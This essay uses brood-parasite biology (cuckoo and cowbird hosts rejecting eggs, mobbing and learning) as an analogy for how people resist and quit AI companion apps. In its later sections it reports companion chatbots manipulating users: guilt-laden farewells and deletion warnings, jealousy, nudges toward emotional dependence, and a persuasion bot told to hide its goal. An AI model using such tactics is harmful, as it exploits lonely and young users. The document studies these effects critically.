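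Some hosts seem never to reject their own eggs by mistake. Ruiz-Raya, Soler and colleagues (2016), in *Egg rejection in blackbirds Turdus merula*, found that blackbirds ejected 80% to 100% of model eggs that imitated those of another species, with no sign that they removed or damaged their own. But they also accepted most models of other blackbirds' eggs. They may avoid mistakes because their threshold is lax enough that they accept any egg that looks like a blackbird's.

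Very rare mistakes can still matter where cuckoos are rare. In a model similar to Davies's, Lindholm calculated the error rate *e* at which accepting and rejecting do equally well:

*e* = *pq*(*x* − 1 − *b*) / (1 − *p*)

A rejecting pair removes a mimetic cuckoo egg with probability 0.19 and breaks an average of 0.3 of its own eggs in the process, from a clutch of four. If cuckoos lay in 1% of nests, a pair that mistakenly throws out one of its own eggs in more than about 0.5% of nests would do better to accept every egg. Errors this rare are easy to miss in field studies. Finding none in 100 nests does not rule out a true rate of up to about 3%. The risk of such mistakes is therefore still a plausible reason for acceptance where parasitism is very rare, but a weak one where cuckoos are common.

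### Evolutionary lag or equilibrium

Biologists have two main explanations for why some hosts accept eggs quite unlike their own. One is evolutionary lag, where these hosts would do better to reject the eggs but the defense has not yet had time to evolve. The other is equilibrium, where acceptance persists because rejecting the eggs would do the host more harm than good.

Davies considers a comparison of cowbird hosts perhaps the most convincing evidence for lag. Brown-headed cowbirds spread across North America over the past two centuries as people cleared forests, which brought them into contact with many new hosts. Birds of grassland and scrub, which have lived with cowbirds for longer, reject more cowbird eggs than forest birds. Among the old hosts, the species that lose the most young to cowbirds also reject the most eggs. The new hosts show no such pattern, as expected if selection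 has not yet had time to fit their behavior to their losses.

A comparison of cowbird and cuckoo hosts is harder to interpret. Of 51 cowbird host species, 27 rejected no more than a quarter of non-mimetic eggs, compared with 15 of 58 cuckoo host species. Only five cowbird hosts had intermediate rejection rates, compared with 17 cuckoo hosts. Evolutionary lag could explain both differences. More cowbird hosts are new, so fewer may have evolved rejection, and heavy parasitism makes rejection spread quickly once it appears, which would leave few species at intermediate rates.

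But a model by the biologist Fugo Takasu predicts a similar split at equilibrium. As the hosts that suffer most evolve to reject cowbird eggs, cowbird numbers fall, and parasitism of the remaining hosts can drop below the level at which rejection would benefit them. When a cuckoo uses only one host species, the same process can leave a stable mix of accepters and rejecters within that species.

Practical constraints can also make acceptance the better choice. Some small-billed hosts cannot remove a thick-shelled cowbird egg, so they can only keep it or abandon the nest. Splendid fairy-wrens in Australia have such a long breeding season that a pair can raise a cuckoo and still produce as many young that year as other pairs. Davies objects that this explains why the cuckoo does them little harm, but not why they don't reject its egg and save themselves the work.

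He expects that some hosts are at equilibrium and others lag behind. Stokke and colleagues still consider lag the most plausible explanation for most cowbird hosts. Similarly, people who do little to resist a companion app may lack a defense because the product is new or because they have little to gain from one, and we can't tell which from their behavior alone.

### Parasites that punish rejection

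The biologist Amotz Zahavi suggested in 1979 that parasites might force hosts to accept their eggs by destroying the nests of those that refuse. This "mafia" strategy can work only if a host that accepts still raises some of its own young. Davies doubts that common cuckoos could use it, because their hosts gain nothing by accepting.

With the payoffs used earlier, if parasites destroyed 56% of nests after a rejection, the average payoff from rejecting would fall from 1.75 to 0.77. That is still better than the zero a reed warbler gets by accepting, but a host that keeps *r* = 1 should then accept however common parasites are.

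Manuel Soler and colleagues reported the first experimental evidence in 1995, from magpies and great spotted cuckoos in Spain. Soler says in the National Wildlife Federation's *Bullies of the Bird World* that predators attacked most of the experimental nests, which astonished the team because they had never seen cuckoos prey on nests. Researchers looked for similar behavior in great spotted cuckoos in Israel and common cuckoos in Japan but did not find it.

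The strongest evidence comes from *Retaliatory mafia behavior by a parasitic cowbird favors host acceptance* (Hoover and Robinson, 2007), a study of 182 prothonotary warbler nests in Illinois. The nests were in boxes on greased poles that other predators could hardly reach. The warblers accept cowbird eggs, so the researchers removed them from some nests. They also controlled whether cowbirds could get into the boxes.

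| Treatment | Nests | Attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Cowbird egg removed, cowbirds could return | 46 | 56% |
| No cowbird egg, cowbirds could enter | 72 | 20% |
| Cowbird egg left in place, cowbirds could return | 32 | 6% |
| Cowbird egg removed, cowbirds then shut out | 16 | None |
| Cowbirds always shut out | 16 | None |

When cowbirds could return, nests from which the researchers had removed the cowbird egg produced 60% fewer young warblers than nests where they had left it. The warblers probably did not destroy their own clutches in response, because no nest failed when the researchers removed the egg and then kept cowbirds out.

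Attacks also benefited the cowbirds directly. Cowbirds laid in 85% of the nests that hosts rebuilt after apparent cowbird attacks, compared with 36% of other nests at the time. This could explain why they also attacked nests without a cowbird egg, a strategy known as farming. Some apparent punishment may be farming too, if a cowbird that finds her egg missing destroys the nest to get another chance to lay. The higher rate of attack after egg removal fits retaliation, but a cowbird may also find it easier to farm a nest she already knows.

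Hoover and Robinson followed only one nesting attempt per pair, so they did not measure how much a pair loses over a whole season by rejecting cowbird eggs. They also note that nest boxes may be unusually easy for cowbirds to find and monitor.

Not all cowbirds seem to retaliate. Turner, Hauber and Reichard (2022), in *Twenty-two years of brood parasitism data do not support the mafia hypothesis*, analyzed records of dark-eyed juncos in Virginia. Juncos raised young more often at the 116 nests from which researchers had removed cowbird eggs than at the 46 where the eggs remained. Only five of those 46 nests produced any young juncos, so juncos there would gain little by accepting cowbird eggs to avoid retaliation. However, the egg removals were not a planned experiment, and cowbirds had reached the area only in the 1960s. Turner and colleagues suggest that retaliation may not have had time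 to evolve there, or that only some cowbirds retaliate.

Zahavi's critics also argued that punishment takes effort and cannot bring back the parasite's lost egg. *Plastic behaviors in hosts promote the emergence of retaliatory parasites* addresses this objection with a model in which retaliation evolves if losing a nest makes hosts more likely to accept the next parasitic egg, because the parasite's later young then benefit. Hoover and Robinson could not test this because their warblers never rejected an egg themselves.

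## How fast host defenses appear and disappear

Hosts can become better defended in three ways, at very different speeds. A gene that promotes a defense can spread over generations, as birds that carry it raise more young. A bird can also learn from its own experience over one or more breeding attempts, or from its neighbors within days. Biologists rarely see the change happen, so they often have to infer its cause from how quickly a defense appeared or disappeared.

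### How fast a gene for rejection could spread

*A Mathematical Model of the Evolution of Host Defensive Behavior* (Takasu, Kawasaki and colleagues, 1993) models a gene that makes birds reject cuckoo eggs. An accepting pair raises a full brood if no cuckoo comes and no young if one does. A rejecting pair always raises a brood, but rejection makes it slightly smaller. In the paper's worked example, half of the adults survive each year. An accepting pair that escapes cuckoos adds 0.7 daughters to the next year's population, and a rejecting pair adds 5% fewer, or 0.665.

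These numbers allow a rough estimate of speed. Suppose, more simply than in the model, that rejecters and accepters each breed true, and that cuckoos lay in a share *p* of nests. Each year the ratio of rejecters to accepters is then multiplied by

(0.5 + 0.665) / (0.5 + 0.7(1 − *p*))

| Share of nests with a cuckoo egg | Yearly change in the ratio | Change in the share of rejecters | Time needed |
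|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | +82% | From 1% to 40% | 7 years |
| 30% | +18% | From 1% to 40% | 26 years |
| 10% | +3% | From 1% to 40% | About 140 years |
| None | −3% | From 40% to 1% | About 140 years |

Very heavy parasitism could build up a defense within a decade, but selection would take more than a century to remove it once the cuckoos had gone. Rejecting eggs would then do the birds only slight harm, and if it did none, selection would not remove the defense at all. The estimate of a decade assumes that 1% of birds already reject eggs. In a population without the gene for rejection, the defense could not spread until a mutation or an immigrant introduced the gene.

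### Learning from neighbors and from one's own eggs

Reed warblers can learn to mob cuckoos from their neighbors. Davies and Welbergen (2009), in *Social transmission of a host defense against cuckoo parasitism*, let warblers watch their neighbors mob either a cuckoo or, as a control, a harmless parrot. Warblers whose neighbors had mobbed a cuckoo became more likely to mob cuckoos on their own territory, but not parrots. Those whose neighbors had mobbed a parrot did not change their response to either bird.

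The commotion of neighbors mobbing cannot alone explain the result, because it had no effect when the target was a parrot. The parrot trials also suggest a limit to this kind of learning, since the warblers did not start attacking parrots after their neighbors did. In *Reed Warbler Hosts Fine-Tune their Defenses to Track Three Decades of Cuckoo Decline*, Thorogood and Davies (2013) estimate that about 30% more pairs mobbed cuckoos after watching their neighbors do so.

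Birds can learn about new enemies in this way. The review *Social learning and culture in birds* describes a study in which people wearing distinctive masks captured American crows. Crows then mobbed people in those masks. The habit spread to young birds and others with no experience of the masks, and it lasted at least five years.

Birds can learn less from their neighbors about foreign eggs, because they cannot reliably watch another pair find and reject one inside a nest. Moskát and colleagues argue that egg recognition has to come from a bird's own experience. In their experiment, 34 pairs of great reed warblers received one foreign egg before they had laid and another later. Nine pairs ejected the first egg and 18 ejected the second. Practice with the first egg probably did not cause the increase, since 13 of 24 pairs that received only the later egg also ejected it. The warblers may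 have needed to see their own eggs before they could recognize a foreign one.

### The decline of defenses at Wicken Fen

Thorogood and Davies followed reed warblers at Wicken Fen in eastern England as cuckoos became scarce. Cuckoos laid in 24% of the warblers' nests in 1985 and 1% in 2012, while the number of warblers stayed about the same. The share of pairs that mobbed a stuffed or wooden cuckoo fell from 90% to 38%.

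Egg rejection fell as well. The warblers rejected model eggs unlike their own at 31 of 42 nests (74%) in 1985 and 1986, 32 of 126 (25%) in 1997 and 11 of 59 (19%) in 2012. (The paper's abstract gives the overall fall as 61% to 11%.)

The warblers showed no sign of having become less aggressive in general, although the samples are small and stop short of 2012. They mobbed a jay at 6 of 12 nests in the late 1980s and 5 of 13 in 2002, and a sparrowhawk at 3 of 11 nests in the late 1980s and 6 of 24 between 2006 and 2008. Ejecting a model egg had not become riskier either, as the warblers lost or damaged their own eggs about as often as before.

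Genetic change is unlikely to explain such a fast decline. Under the assumptions used above, a fall from 74% to 25% would take about 70 years even with no cuckoos, or about 35 years if rejection reduced a brood by 10% instead of 5%. At Wicken Fen it took about 12 years, and some cuckoos remained. An earlier analysis with the full genetic model also found the decline too fast for genetic change alone.

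Differences between nests provide more direct evidence. Warblers were more likely to reject a model egg if they had laid when cuckoos were parasitizing many nests. In the fitted curve, each ten-percentage-point rise in the parasitism rate roughly doubled the odds of rejection, and data from other reed warbler populations in Europe gave a similar slope. However, when Thorogood and Davies looked only at 1985 and 1986, the relationship was weaker and could have been due to chance, so some of the overall pattern may reflect other differences between years.

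A reed warbler that can adjust its defenses to local conditions should do better than one with a fixed response, because rejecting eggs is beneficial only above a certain level of parasitism. Reed beds are scattered, and the number of cuckoos at each one can change from year to year. Young warblers settle an average of 47 km from where they hatched, so their parents' level of risk is a poor guide to their own.

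Such a bird still needs to know when the risk is high. In the 1980s, warblers rejected mimetic eggs more often after seeing a cuckoo at the nest, but by 2012 they no longer did. That year, 1 of 14 pairs rejected a mimetic egg after seeing a model cuckoo, compared with 3 of 26 pairs that saw no model. Thorogood and Davies suggest that many warblers no longer knew cuckoos were a threat, because so few had met one.

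### A new host in Japan

In central Japan, defenses increased about as quickly as they declined at Wicken Fen. Common cuckoos there began to parasitize azure-winged magpies between the late 1960s and the mid-1970s. Nakamura (1990), in *Brood Parasitism by the Cuckoo Cuculus canorus in Japan*, explains that both species had expanded their ranges until they overlapped. In most regions, the cuckoos started using magpie nests 10 to 15 years after their ranges began to overlap. In one local population, they eventually laid in 79.6% of magpie nests.

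The magpies did not reject cuckoo eggs at first. Takasu and colleagues report that magpies in Nagano city rejected 34.7% of the eggs after about 15 years of parasitism, and those in Azumino rejected 41.7% after about 20. *Dynamic relationships between the Common Cuckoo and a new host* (Nakamura, 1998) reports that the magpies also became more aggressive toward cuckoos within ten years. One population still died out. In two other regions, magpie numbers recovered after the cuckoos declined.

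A common explanation for this rapid change, described in *Host personality and seasonal parasitism risk do not account for egg rejection* (Jiang, Liang and Zhang, 2025), is that the magpies already had a flexible ability to reject eggs and learned to use it against cuckoos. Biologists have favored it partly because the change seemed too fast to be genetic. That argument is weaker here than at Wicken Fen, because with cuckoos in 80% of nests, even a rare gene for rejection could have become common within a decade.

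Magpies that cuckoos do not parasitize provide better evidence for an older ability. Jiang and colleagues put a quail egg in each of 31 nests in northeastern China, where at least three years of observation had found no parasitism, and the magpies rejected it at 28. Aviles (2004), in *Egg rejection by Iberian azure-winged magpies Cyanopica cyanus*, found that a closely related magpie in Iberia, which also showed no sign of being parasitized, rejected 73.7% of model great spotted cuckoo eggs.

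But the Chinese magpies seem to reject foreign eggs even when cuckoos are absent. They rejected the quail egg at 13 of 16 nests before cuckoos arrived for the season and at all 15 nests afterward, a difference that could be due to chance. If Japanese magpies had the same ability, it is unclear why they did not use it at first.

The kind of egg may be part of the answer. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Geographical Variation in Egg Rejection by Azure‐Winged Magpies (Cyanopica cyanus) Across China*, tested three populations with red and blue clay eggs, and the magpies rejected nearly all of them. At one of the sites, another parasite, the Asian koel, had laid in 10 of 242 nests. The magpies kept all the koel eggs, which look much like their own to a human eye. The Japanese rates are for real cuckoo eggs, so they may understate how often those magpies would have rejected bright red ones.

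### Seventy years of heavy parasitism in Hungary

Heavy parasitism does not always lead hosts to reject more eggs. Zölei, Bán and Moskát (2015), in *No change in common cuckoo Cuculus canorus parasitism*, compared records of great reed warblers in Hungary from 1940–1942, 1998–1999 and 2006–2007. Cuckoos laid eggs in 52% to 64% of nests in all three periods. The warblers rejected between about a third and just under half of the cuckoo eggs, with no clear change over time. People had removed most of the reeds from the original site by the time of the later studies, which took place about 80 km away, but the researchers consider all the birds part of one interbreeding population.

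By the calculation used earlier, parasitism of 60% would raise the share of rejecters from 1% to 40% in about ten years, and the share would keep rising. Something must be holding the increase back. Zölei and colleagues think the population would soon disappear without immigrants because so many broods fail. If many immigrants come from places with few cuckoos and are poor at recognizing foreign eggs, they would slow the evolution of better defenses.

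Egg mimicry may also slow the spread of rejection. The calculation assumes that a rejecter always spots the cuckoo egg, but a bird with the gene for rejection gains nothing from it if the egg looks like its own. The warblers may also be at equilibrium, with nothing to gain from stricter rejection.

Red-backed shrikes, another Hungarian host, developed a much stronger defense. They were once a favorite host of cuckoos there, but they came to reject 93.3% of foreign eggs, and the cuckoos stopped using them.

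### Defenses that outlast the parasite

Birds that people have moved to places without cuckoos show how long a defense can last. Red-billed leiothrixes, small Asian songbirds, have lived in Hawaii since 1911. For *Egg color variation, but not egg rejection behavior, changes in a cuckoo host*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2014) put a white clay egg in nests there and in China. Apart from one deserted nest in each place, the birds rejected it at all 17 nests in Hawaii and all 19 in China, usually within a day.

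A pure white egg is easy to spot, so this test could have missed a decline in the ability to detect a closer match. Japan, where people have also introduced the species, may be an exception. *The First Record of Brood Parasitism* (Tojo and Nakamura, 2014) describes a pair there that accepted a cuckoo egg clearly different from its own, but one nest is weak evidence about a whole population.

In Hawaii, the leiothrixes' own eggs had come to vary more within a clutch and less between clutches in some aspects of color, which would make a well-matched foreign egg harder to recognize.

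Similar changes may explain a disagreement about village weavers, African birds that people introduced to the Caribbean island of Hispaniola at least two centuries ago. In *The decline of an adaptation in the absence of a presumed selection pressure* (1989), Cruz and Wiley found that weavers there accepted dummy eggs and eggs unlike their own, and suggested that egg rejection had declined without parasites. But *Egg rejection behavior in a population exposed to parasitism* (2008) cites later studies by other researchers who found that weavers elsewhere on the island did not generally accept such eggs.

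One of those researchers, Lahti, also studied introduced weavers on Mauritius. According to Yang and colleagues, he concluded that the birds' ability to recognize foreign eggs had not clearly declined, but that their own eggs had become less distinctive. A weaver could therefore reject fewer foreign eggs even with its ability intact, because they had become harder to tell from its own.

Some former hosts also keep defenses against adult parasites, though often in a less specific form. *The ghosts of parasitism past* reports that Australian reed warblers still defend their nests against them but do not distinguish between parasite species. Lawson and colleagues (2020) studied whiteheads, small New Zealand songbirds, on an island without cuckoos and found that they gave alarm calls as much at a model cuckoo as at an owl. Whiteheads that live alongside cuckoos respond differently to the two.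 The island birds may have kept a general response to danger and lost a more specific one, although the researchers acknowledge limitations.

### Reed warblers that no longer respond to a warning

One might expect reed warblers to keep their flexible defenses for a long time. Thorogood and Davies suggested in 2013 that the senses and brain processes behind these defenses may require few resources to maintain, and that birds arriving from parasitized areas could keep the necessary genes in the population. A population without cuckoos might then look defenseless until a cuckoo appeared.

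*Relaxed selection diminishes social memory and expression of host defenses against cuckoos* (2026) tested this in Finland and Sicily, where reed warblers had lived apart from cuckoos for 100 to 1,000 years. At about 80 nests in Finland and 40 in Sicily, the researchers showed pairs a model cuckoo, gave them social information about either a cuckoo or a control bird (a magpie in Finland, a teal in Sicily), and then showed them the model cuckoo again.

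The warning had little effect. It increased mobbing only among birds that had already mobbed the first model, and only in the population that had lost contact with cuckoos more recently. In Finland, where the researchers also tested egg rejection, few or no pairs rejected a foreign egg, and the warning made no difference. Similar methods had increased egg rejection tenfold in places with cuckoos.

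These results fit Lindholm's at Llangorse Lake, where a stuffed cuckoo and recorded calls also failed to increase egg rejection. They suggest that a population can lose the ability to respond to a warning, as well as the defense itself. But birds that have never met a cuckoo may need more than one warning. Researchers could separate genetic loss from lack of experience by raising young from both kinds of population under the same conditions.

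### What a fast defense needs

| Defense | How quickly it can increase | What must already exist |
|---|---|---|
| Mobbing learned from neighbors | Days | A tendency to mob, and neighbors that recognize the parasite |
| Stricter egg rejection when risk rises | Days | An ability to recognize foreign eggs, and signs of danger |
| Better recognition of one's own eggs | One or more breeding attempts | An ability to learn, and a chance to see one's own eggs |
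| A greater inherited tendency to reject eggs | Decades, or about one decade under very heavy parasitism | Some birds with the gene |
| More distinctive eggs | Decades or longer | Inherited differences in egg color or pattern |

The fastest defenses all build on abilities that evolved earlier. A reed warbler can learn from a neighbor within days that cuckoos are dangerous, but the warning may have no effect unless the bird already has a suitable response to adjust, such as mobbing.

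Flexible defenses also depend on reliable information. Thorogood and Davies point out that a common cuckoo near a reed bed probably means trouble for reed warblers, because each female favors one host species. A brown-headed cowbird uses many host species, so its presence is a poorer guide to the risk for any one of them. Parasites can weaken a flexible defense by staying out of sight.

People evolve far too slowly to adapt genetically to companion apps, which companies can change from one month to the next. Learned defenses could keep up better, but people can learn from one another only what they see or hear about. A friend's conversations with a companion are usually private, so they are hidden from others like the eggs in a neighboring bird's nest, whereas other birds can watch that neighbor mob a cuckoo.

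## How users recognize, resist and leave AI companions

People have rough equivalents of the defenses host birds use against cuckoos. They can recognize that a comforting message comes from a machine, avoid getting close to the machine, leave after a bond has formed, or learn from what happens to others. Researchers have tested recognition in experiments, but most of what they know about quitting and the influence of other people comes from interviews and online posts.

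### How an AI label changes a comforting message

A message comforts people less when they know that AI wrote it. According to a USC news release, Yidan Yin, Nan Jia and Cheryl Wakslak found that AI-written messages made recipients feel more "heard" than messages from untrained people did, but the feeling weakened once recipients learned the source. When the three researchers labeled every reply accurately, people felt equally heard by the AI and by a person, according to *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*.

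Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, held the text constant and varied its stated author. Across nine studies, 6,282 people received AI-written replies to their own emotional situations, and the researchers attributed some of the replies to a human. People rated the replies attributed to a human as more empathic and supportive, and felt better after reading them. The difference arose mainly with replies that expressed shared feeling or care, which are a large part of what companion apps offer. It persisted across language models, reply lengths and response delays.

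Given a choice, people also tend to seek empathy from a person, even when they rate the AI's empathy higher, according to *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*. The review *AI-Generated Empathy* adds that this preference can hold when people have to wait for the human reply. But it protects them only if someone is available, and there may be nobody when they want comfort at two in the morning.

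These experiments measured reactions to individual replies, not bonds that grew over months. Someone who finds each reply a little less comforting because a machine wrote it could still become attached over many messages.

### Attachment despite knowing

Most of the Replika users interviewed for *Digital Companionship* (2025) described an emotional connection to the chatbot at least as strong as those they had with people. They still knew it was artificial, though many were ambivalent about what exactly it was.

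Recognizing that a chatbot is not human can make it easier to open up to. In *Seeking Emotional and Mental Health Support From Generative AI*, a 20-year-old man says that ChatGPT responded like someone who cared about his father's death. He sensed that no human was behind the messages, and he told it more because he did not feel like a burden.

Namvarpour and colleagues studied Reddit posts by people who were probably teenagers. One felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because it seemed to hurt a chatbot that the poster knew was not real. Another sometimes remembered an event and could not tell whether it had happened in a chat or in real life. A person can therefore know during a conversation that they are talking to an AI and still confuse the conversation with real life later.

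Some people find that recognizing a chatbot as a machine spoils the effect. In *User Perceptions of a Large Language Model–Based Chatbot for Cognitive Reappraisal*, a participant who tried a chatbot for stress complained that "the whole mimicking empathy is annoying". Another could tell it was a bot but felt it was trying to understand. People who react like the first participant probably stop early and rarely appear in studies of companion users, so those studies cannot show how often recognition prevents a bond.

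The reed warblers at Llangorse Lake also pecked at foreign eggs and then kept them. Unlike warblers, people can reason about a signal while they are still responding to it, and later act on that reasoning to reduce their exposure. Someone who notices that a companion's messages always draw them back can turn off notifications the next morning, when the pull is weaker.

### Whether reminders help

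Some jurisdictions now require chatbots to remind users that they are not human. In a 2026 opinion paper, Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argue that these reminders may not help people who chose to talk to a chatbot, or may even harm them. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarizes their reasoning. People often confide in a chatbot because it is not human and will not judge or tease them, and confiding strengthens attachment. A reminder could strengthen the attachment it is meant to prevent. It could also make isolated people feel more alone by reminding them that their only source of support is not a person.

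Their most serious concern is that a reminder could contribute to suicidal thoughts in someone who wants to join the companion in its own world. *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) reports roughly similar beliefs among young adults with AI partners, 4 of 16 of whom suggested that the partner might someday transcend the digital world, perhaps to meet them in an afterlife. But nobody has shown that reminders cause such harm, and Laestadius and Campos-Castillo call for research on when to send them.

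A large experiment supports the first half of their argument, that reminders may do nothing. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 UK adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a government policy. One group saw no label. A second saw a card before the chat and a banner during it, both labeling the content as AI-generated. A third group's card also quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its goal.

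| What participants saw | Shift toward the policy, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| No label | 12.6 |
| AI label | 13.1 |
| AI label and the chatbot's instructions | 6.3 |

The AI label did not meaningfully change how persuasive the chatbot was, how warmly people felt about it or whether they found it manipulative. Participants learned almost nothing from the label, since 98% to 99% of them in every group knew they had talked to an AI. Nearly 30% of those who saw no label mistakenly remembered seeing one.

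Disclosing the instructions halved the persuasive effect. It also made people rate the chatbot 5 points colder and mentally argue against it more. Reed warblers likewise rejected more model eggs after a stuffed cuckoo alerted them to a threat.

A companion app could similarly disclose that its company earns more when conversations last longer, if that is the case. Whether this would weaken attachment is unknown. After the two compulsory rounds, people who had read the chatbot's instructions did not leave sooner than the group without a label. They wrote slightly more messages (3.4 compared with 3.0). Some people angered by Jessie's manipulative farewells also stayed to send an irritated reply. Understanding a chatbot's purpose may do more to stop it from changing people's opinions than to shorten their conversations with it.

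The way an operator presents a chatbot can also make users less guarded. PsyPost's *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* describes a small increase in disclosure even among people who knew the chatbot was not human. A character that claims to have had a childhood might undo a reminder, shown a minute earlier, that it is an AI.

### Emotional support that begins by accident

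In *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, Yaoxi Shi and colleagues argue that people often form a bond with an AI without clearly deciding to. This makes the bond harder to avoid. For example, someone asks a general assistant for help with a tense email and complains about a colleague while explaining the problem. The assistant sympathizes, which encourages the person to say more. The exchange goes better than they expected, so they are more likely to turn to AI the next time they are upset. Each choice to do so makes the next one easier, which Shi and colleagues call path dependence.

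A US survey found that about 25% of users had turned to AI for emotional support, although only about 3% of conversations with ChatGPT and Claude involve it. Chatbots also invite these conversations. In *Generative Confidants* (2026), 12 participants received repeated assurances such as "I'm here whenever you need to talk", and one assistant wrote, "I feel this in my bones".

The main evidence for path dependence is the 28-day ChatGPT trial.

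| Topic of daily conversation | Preference for human support | Preference for AI support |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | Down 10.3% | Up 11.6% |
| Anything | Down 5.4% | Up 9.5% |
| Impersonal | Little change | Little change |

The people in the first row were told to discuss personal matters, so their results show the effects of such conversations but not how often people have them without being asked. Those who could talk about anything came closer to ordinary use. Both results rely on stated preferences, which may not match whom people actually turn to.

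Many people deliberately seek an AI companion. Participants in Chen and Hiniker's study said they had looked for company when lonely, for a partner who would be hard to find in real life, or for sexual conversation. But one woman's relationship with her Replika began when she told it she was afraid of failing a mathematics exam, and 6 of the 16 participants had formed their relationships with general assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude or DeepSeek. The researchers recruited people with AI partners, so these numbers do not measure how common each route is.

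A host bird can mob a cuckoo because the cuckoo has to come to the nest. Downloading a companion app similarly gives a person a moment to stop and decide. But someone who grows attached to a general assistant is already using it for other things, and there may be no point at which they could recognize a new relationship and decline it.

A fixed rule, such as never discussing feelings with an assistant, might protect people better than vigilance. The trial suggests this because participants assigned only impersonal topics hardly changed their preferences. Like the reed warbler's time limit on parental care, the rule does not depend on recognizing the danger. But the participants did not have to choose their own topics, and someone who has just argued with a colleague may find the rule hard to keep. Shi and colleagues propose that the assistant notify users when a conversation turns from a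 task to emotional support. They do not report testing the idea, and such a notice could be as uninformative as an AI label if users already know that they are upset.

### Quitting and coming back

Seven of the 16 people in Chen and Hiniker's study had broken up with an AI partner, and five of them had gone back. The participants seem to be the same people who described their companions' pleas and jealousy in another paper, so the two papers are not independent evidence.

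People often left because their circumstances had changed. A student who had used his companion to relieve stress no longer needed it once his exams were over. A woman who had turned to an AI after a breakup deleted the app about two months later, when she was spending more time with friends. Another participant missed doing things together, because her companion could only discuss a film by searching the web for something to say. Memory failures and lost conversations also led people to leave.

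Users who returned to their companions mostly described loneliness. One man went back after about a year and thought he would need his companions less if he had a more active social life. A woman who could not go a few days without hers said, "It feels like taking drugs".

*Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (2025) found a similar cycle in 318 posts about Character.AI by people who gave their age as 13 to 17. In 60 posts, the writers were frustrated that they could not cut down, and in 15 they described quitting and starting again. Some deleted the app when they saw the problem clearly, then reinstalled it when they felt low. New friends, partners or other social contact reduced use in 18 posts. In 17, the writers said that stricter content filters had made the chats dull. A company can therefore weaken a habit by making its product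 less appealing, but this does not relieve the loneliness that drives the habit.

In *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) analyzed 334 Reddit entries about compulsive use. They distinguished people absorbed in fictional roleplay, people attached to a companion and people who could not stop asking questions. In 79 entries, the writers said whether a strategy for stopping had worked. The table lists the most common strategies.

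| Strategy | Who reported it | Helpful | Not helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting down or deleting the app or account | All three groups | 13 | 15 |
| Hobbies or other outlets, such as writing and gaming | Roleplay users | 18 | 1 |
| Making real connections | Companion users | 4 | 0 |
| Making real connections | Roleplay users | 0 | 3 |

Deletion alone failed slightly more often than it worked. Replacing the AI with something that met the same need, such as writing stories or seeing old friends, seems to have worked better. But only seven entries concern real connections, and people who quit without difficulty have little reason to post about it. Some people may also have taken up hobbies because the habit was already fading. The posts are self-descriptions rather than diagnoses, and Shen and colleagues acknowledge that critics doubt whether chatbot addiction is a valid concept.

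Companies can make it harder for users to delete their accounts. When users tried to delete a Character.AI account, a message warned that they would lose their characters, their chats and "the love that we shared". One user objected to the word "we" and thought the message would make children reconsider.

Other users see a problem but stay. Participants in *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (2026) who identified harms in their AI relationships tried to regulate their use instead of disengaging, which resembles tolerance in birds that host brood parasites. One participant warned that the AI can feed delusions in users who do not monitor themselves.

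Quitting an AI companion seems to last longer when a person has somewhere else to turn, much as deserting a cuckoo chick benefits a fairy-wren only if there is time to breed again. Dependence can weaken that alternative. A user quoted in *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) said that relying on chatbots for emotional support was making it harder to ask friends, family or professionals for help. Desertion is final because the chick dies, but a person who quits can reinstall the app within a minute on a bad evening.

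### Mockery, warnings and recommendations

Reed warblers learn to mob cuckoos by watching their neighbors. People also learn about AI companions from one another, but the same sources can encourage or discourage use. In Chen and Hiniker's study, two participants started using AI companions after seeing a TikTok user's conversation or a YouTuber's experiments. Another discovered Character.AI through a TikTok video of a girl chatting with a game character. She later watched videos that mocked people for relying on AI, felt ashamed and began to question what she was doing.

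Disapproval did not reliably make people stop. A man whose artist friends strongly opposed AI kept using it but told them he did not, and said he hated "living a lie". Another participant thought the worst part of his relationship was that he could not tell anyone about it. *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions* (2026) reports fear of embarrassment in 552 of the Character.AI posts studied, and some users tried to hide their identities.

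Mockery draws attention to the user of an AI companion, unlike mobbing, which alerts a bird to the cuckoo. This gives the user a reason to hide the relationship rather than end it, so friends are less likely to notice a problem and others cannot learn from it. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) likewise suggests that people who reveal their use may face stigma and then reach out to others less.

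*Large Language Lovers* (2026) reports that a few participants found full understanding among people close to them, while others had to coax people into understanding. Many preferred private or invitation-only forums because public ones exposed them to harassment. *The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026) describes users on the Chinese platform Rednote who became friends and helped one another, which eased the stigma and kept them from withdrawing into their AI relationships.

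Such communities can reduce isolation while making AI relationships seem more normal. They may also give few warnings about the companies. *My Boyfriend is AI* found concerns about emotional manipulation by companies in only 2.3% of one community's posts. Other forums are for people who want to quit. In the study of teenagers' posts about Character.AI, 36 of the 318 posts asked for advice on stopping. Davies and Welbergen tested how neighbors influence warblers, but none of these studies tested whether a friend's warning or a forum's advice changes how much someone uses an AI.

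### Who seems least able to resist

**Age.** De Freitas suggests that adolescents are especially vulnerable because their sensitivity to social cues develops before their impulse control. The posts that Namvarpour and colleagues collected fit this idea. Some of the writers wanted support without asking a parent's permission, and one had a panic attack when they found the site down. But the researchers inferred age from the text and did not compare teenagers with adults, who may react to an outage in the same way. De Freitas's concern about older people is untested too.

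The evidence on loneliness is somewhat stronger, because it comes from several kinds of research. Shen and colleagues found that loneliness was a common theme in posts by attached users, appearing in 23 entries. They also cite work linking social exclusion to problematic use through loneliness, social anxiety and fear of being judged. Folk and Dunn found that isolation predicted later chatbot use, but this is clearer evidence of who turns to AI than of who is worse at resisting it. A lonely person may use a companion more because they gain more from it.

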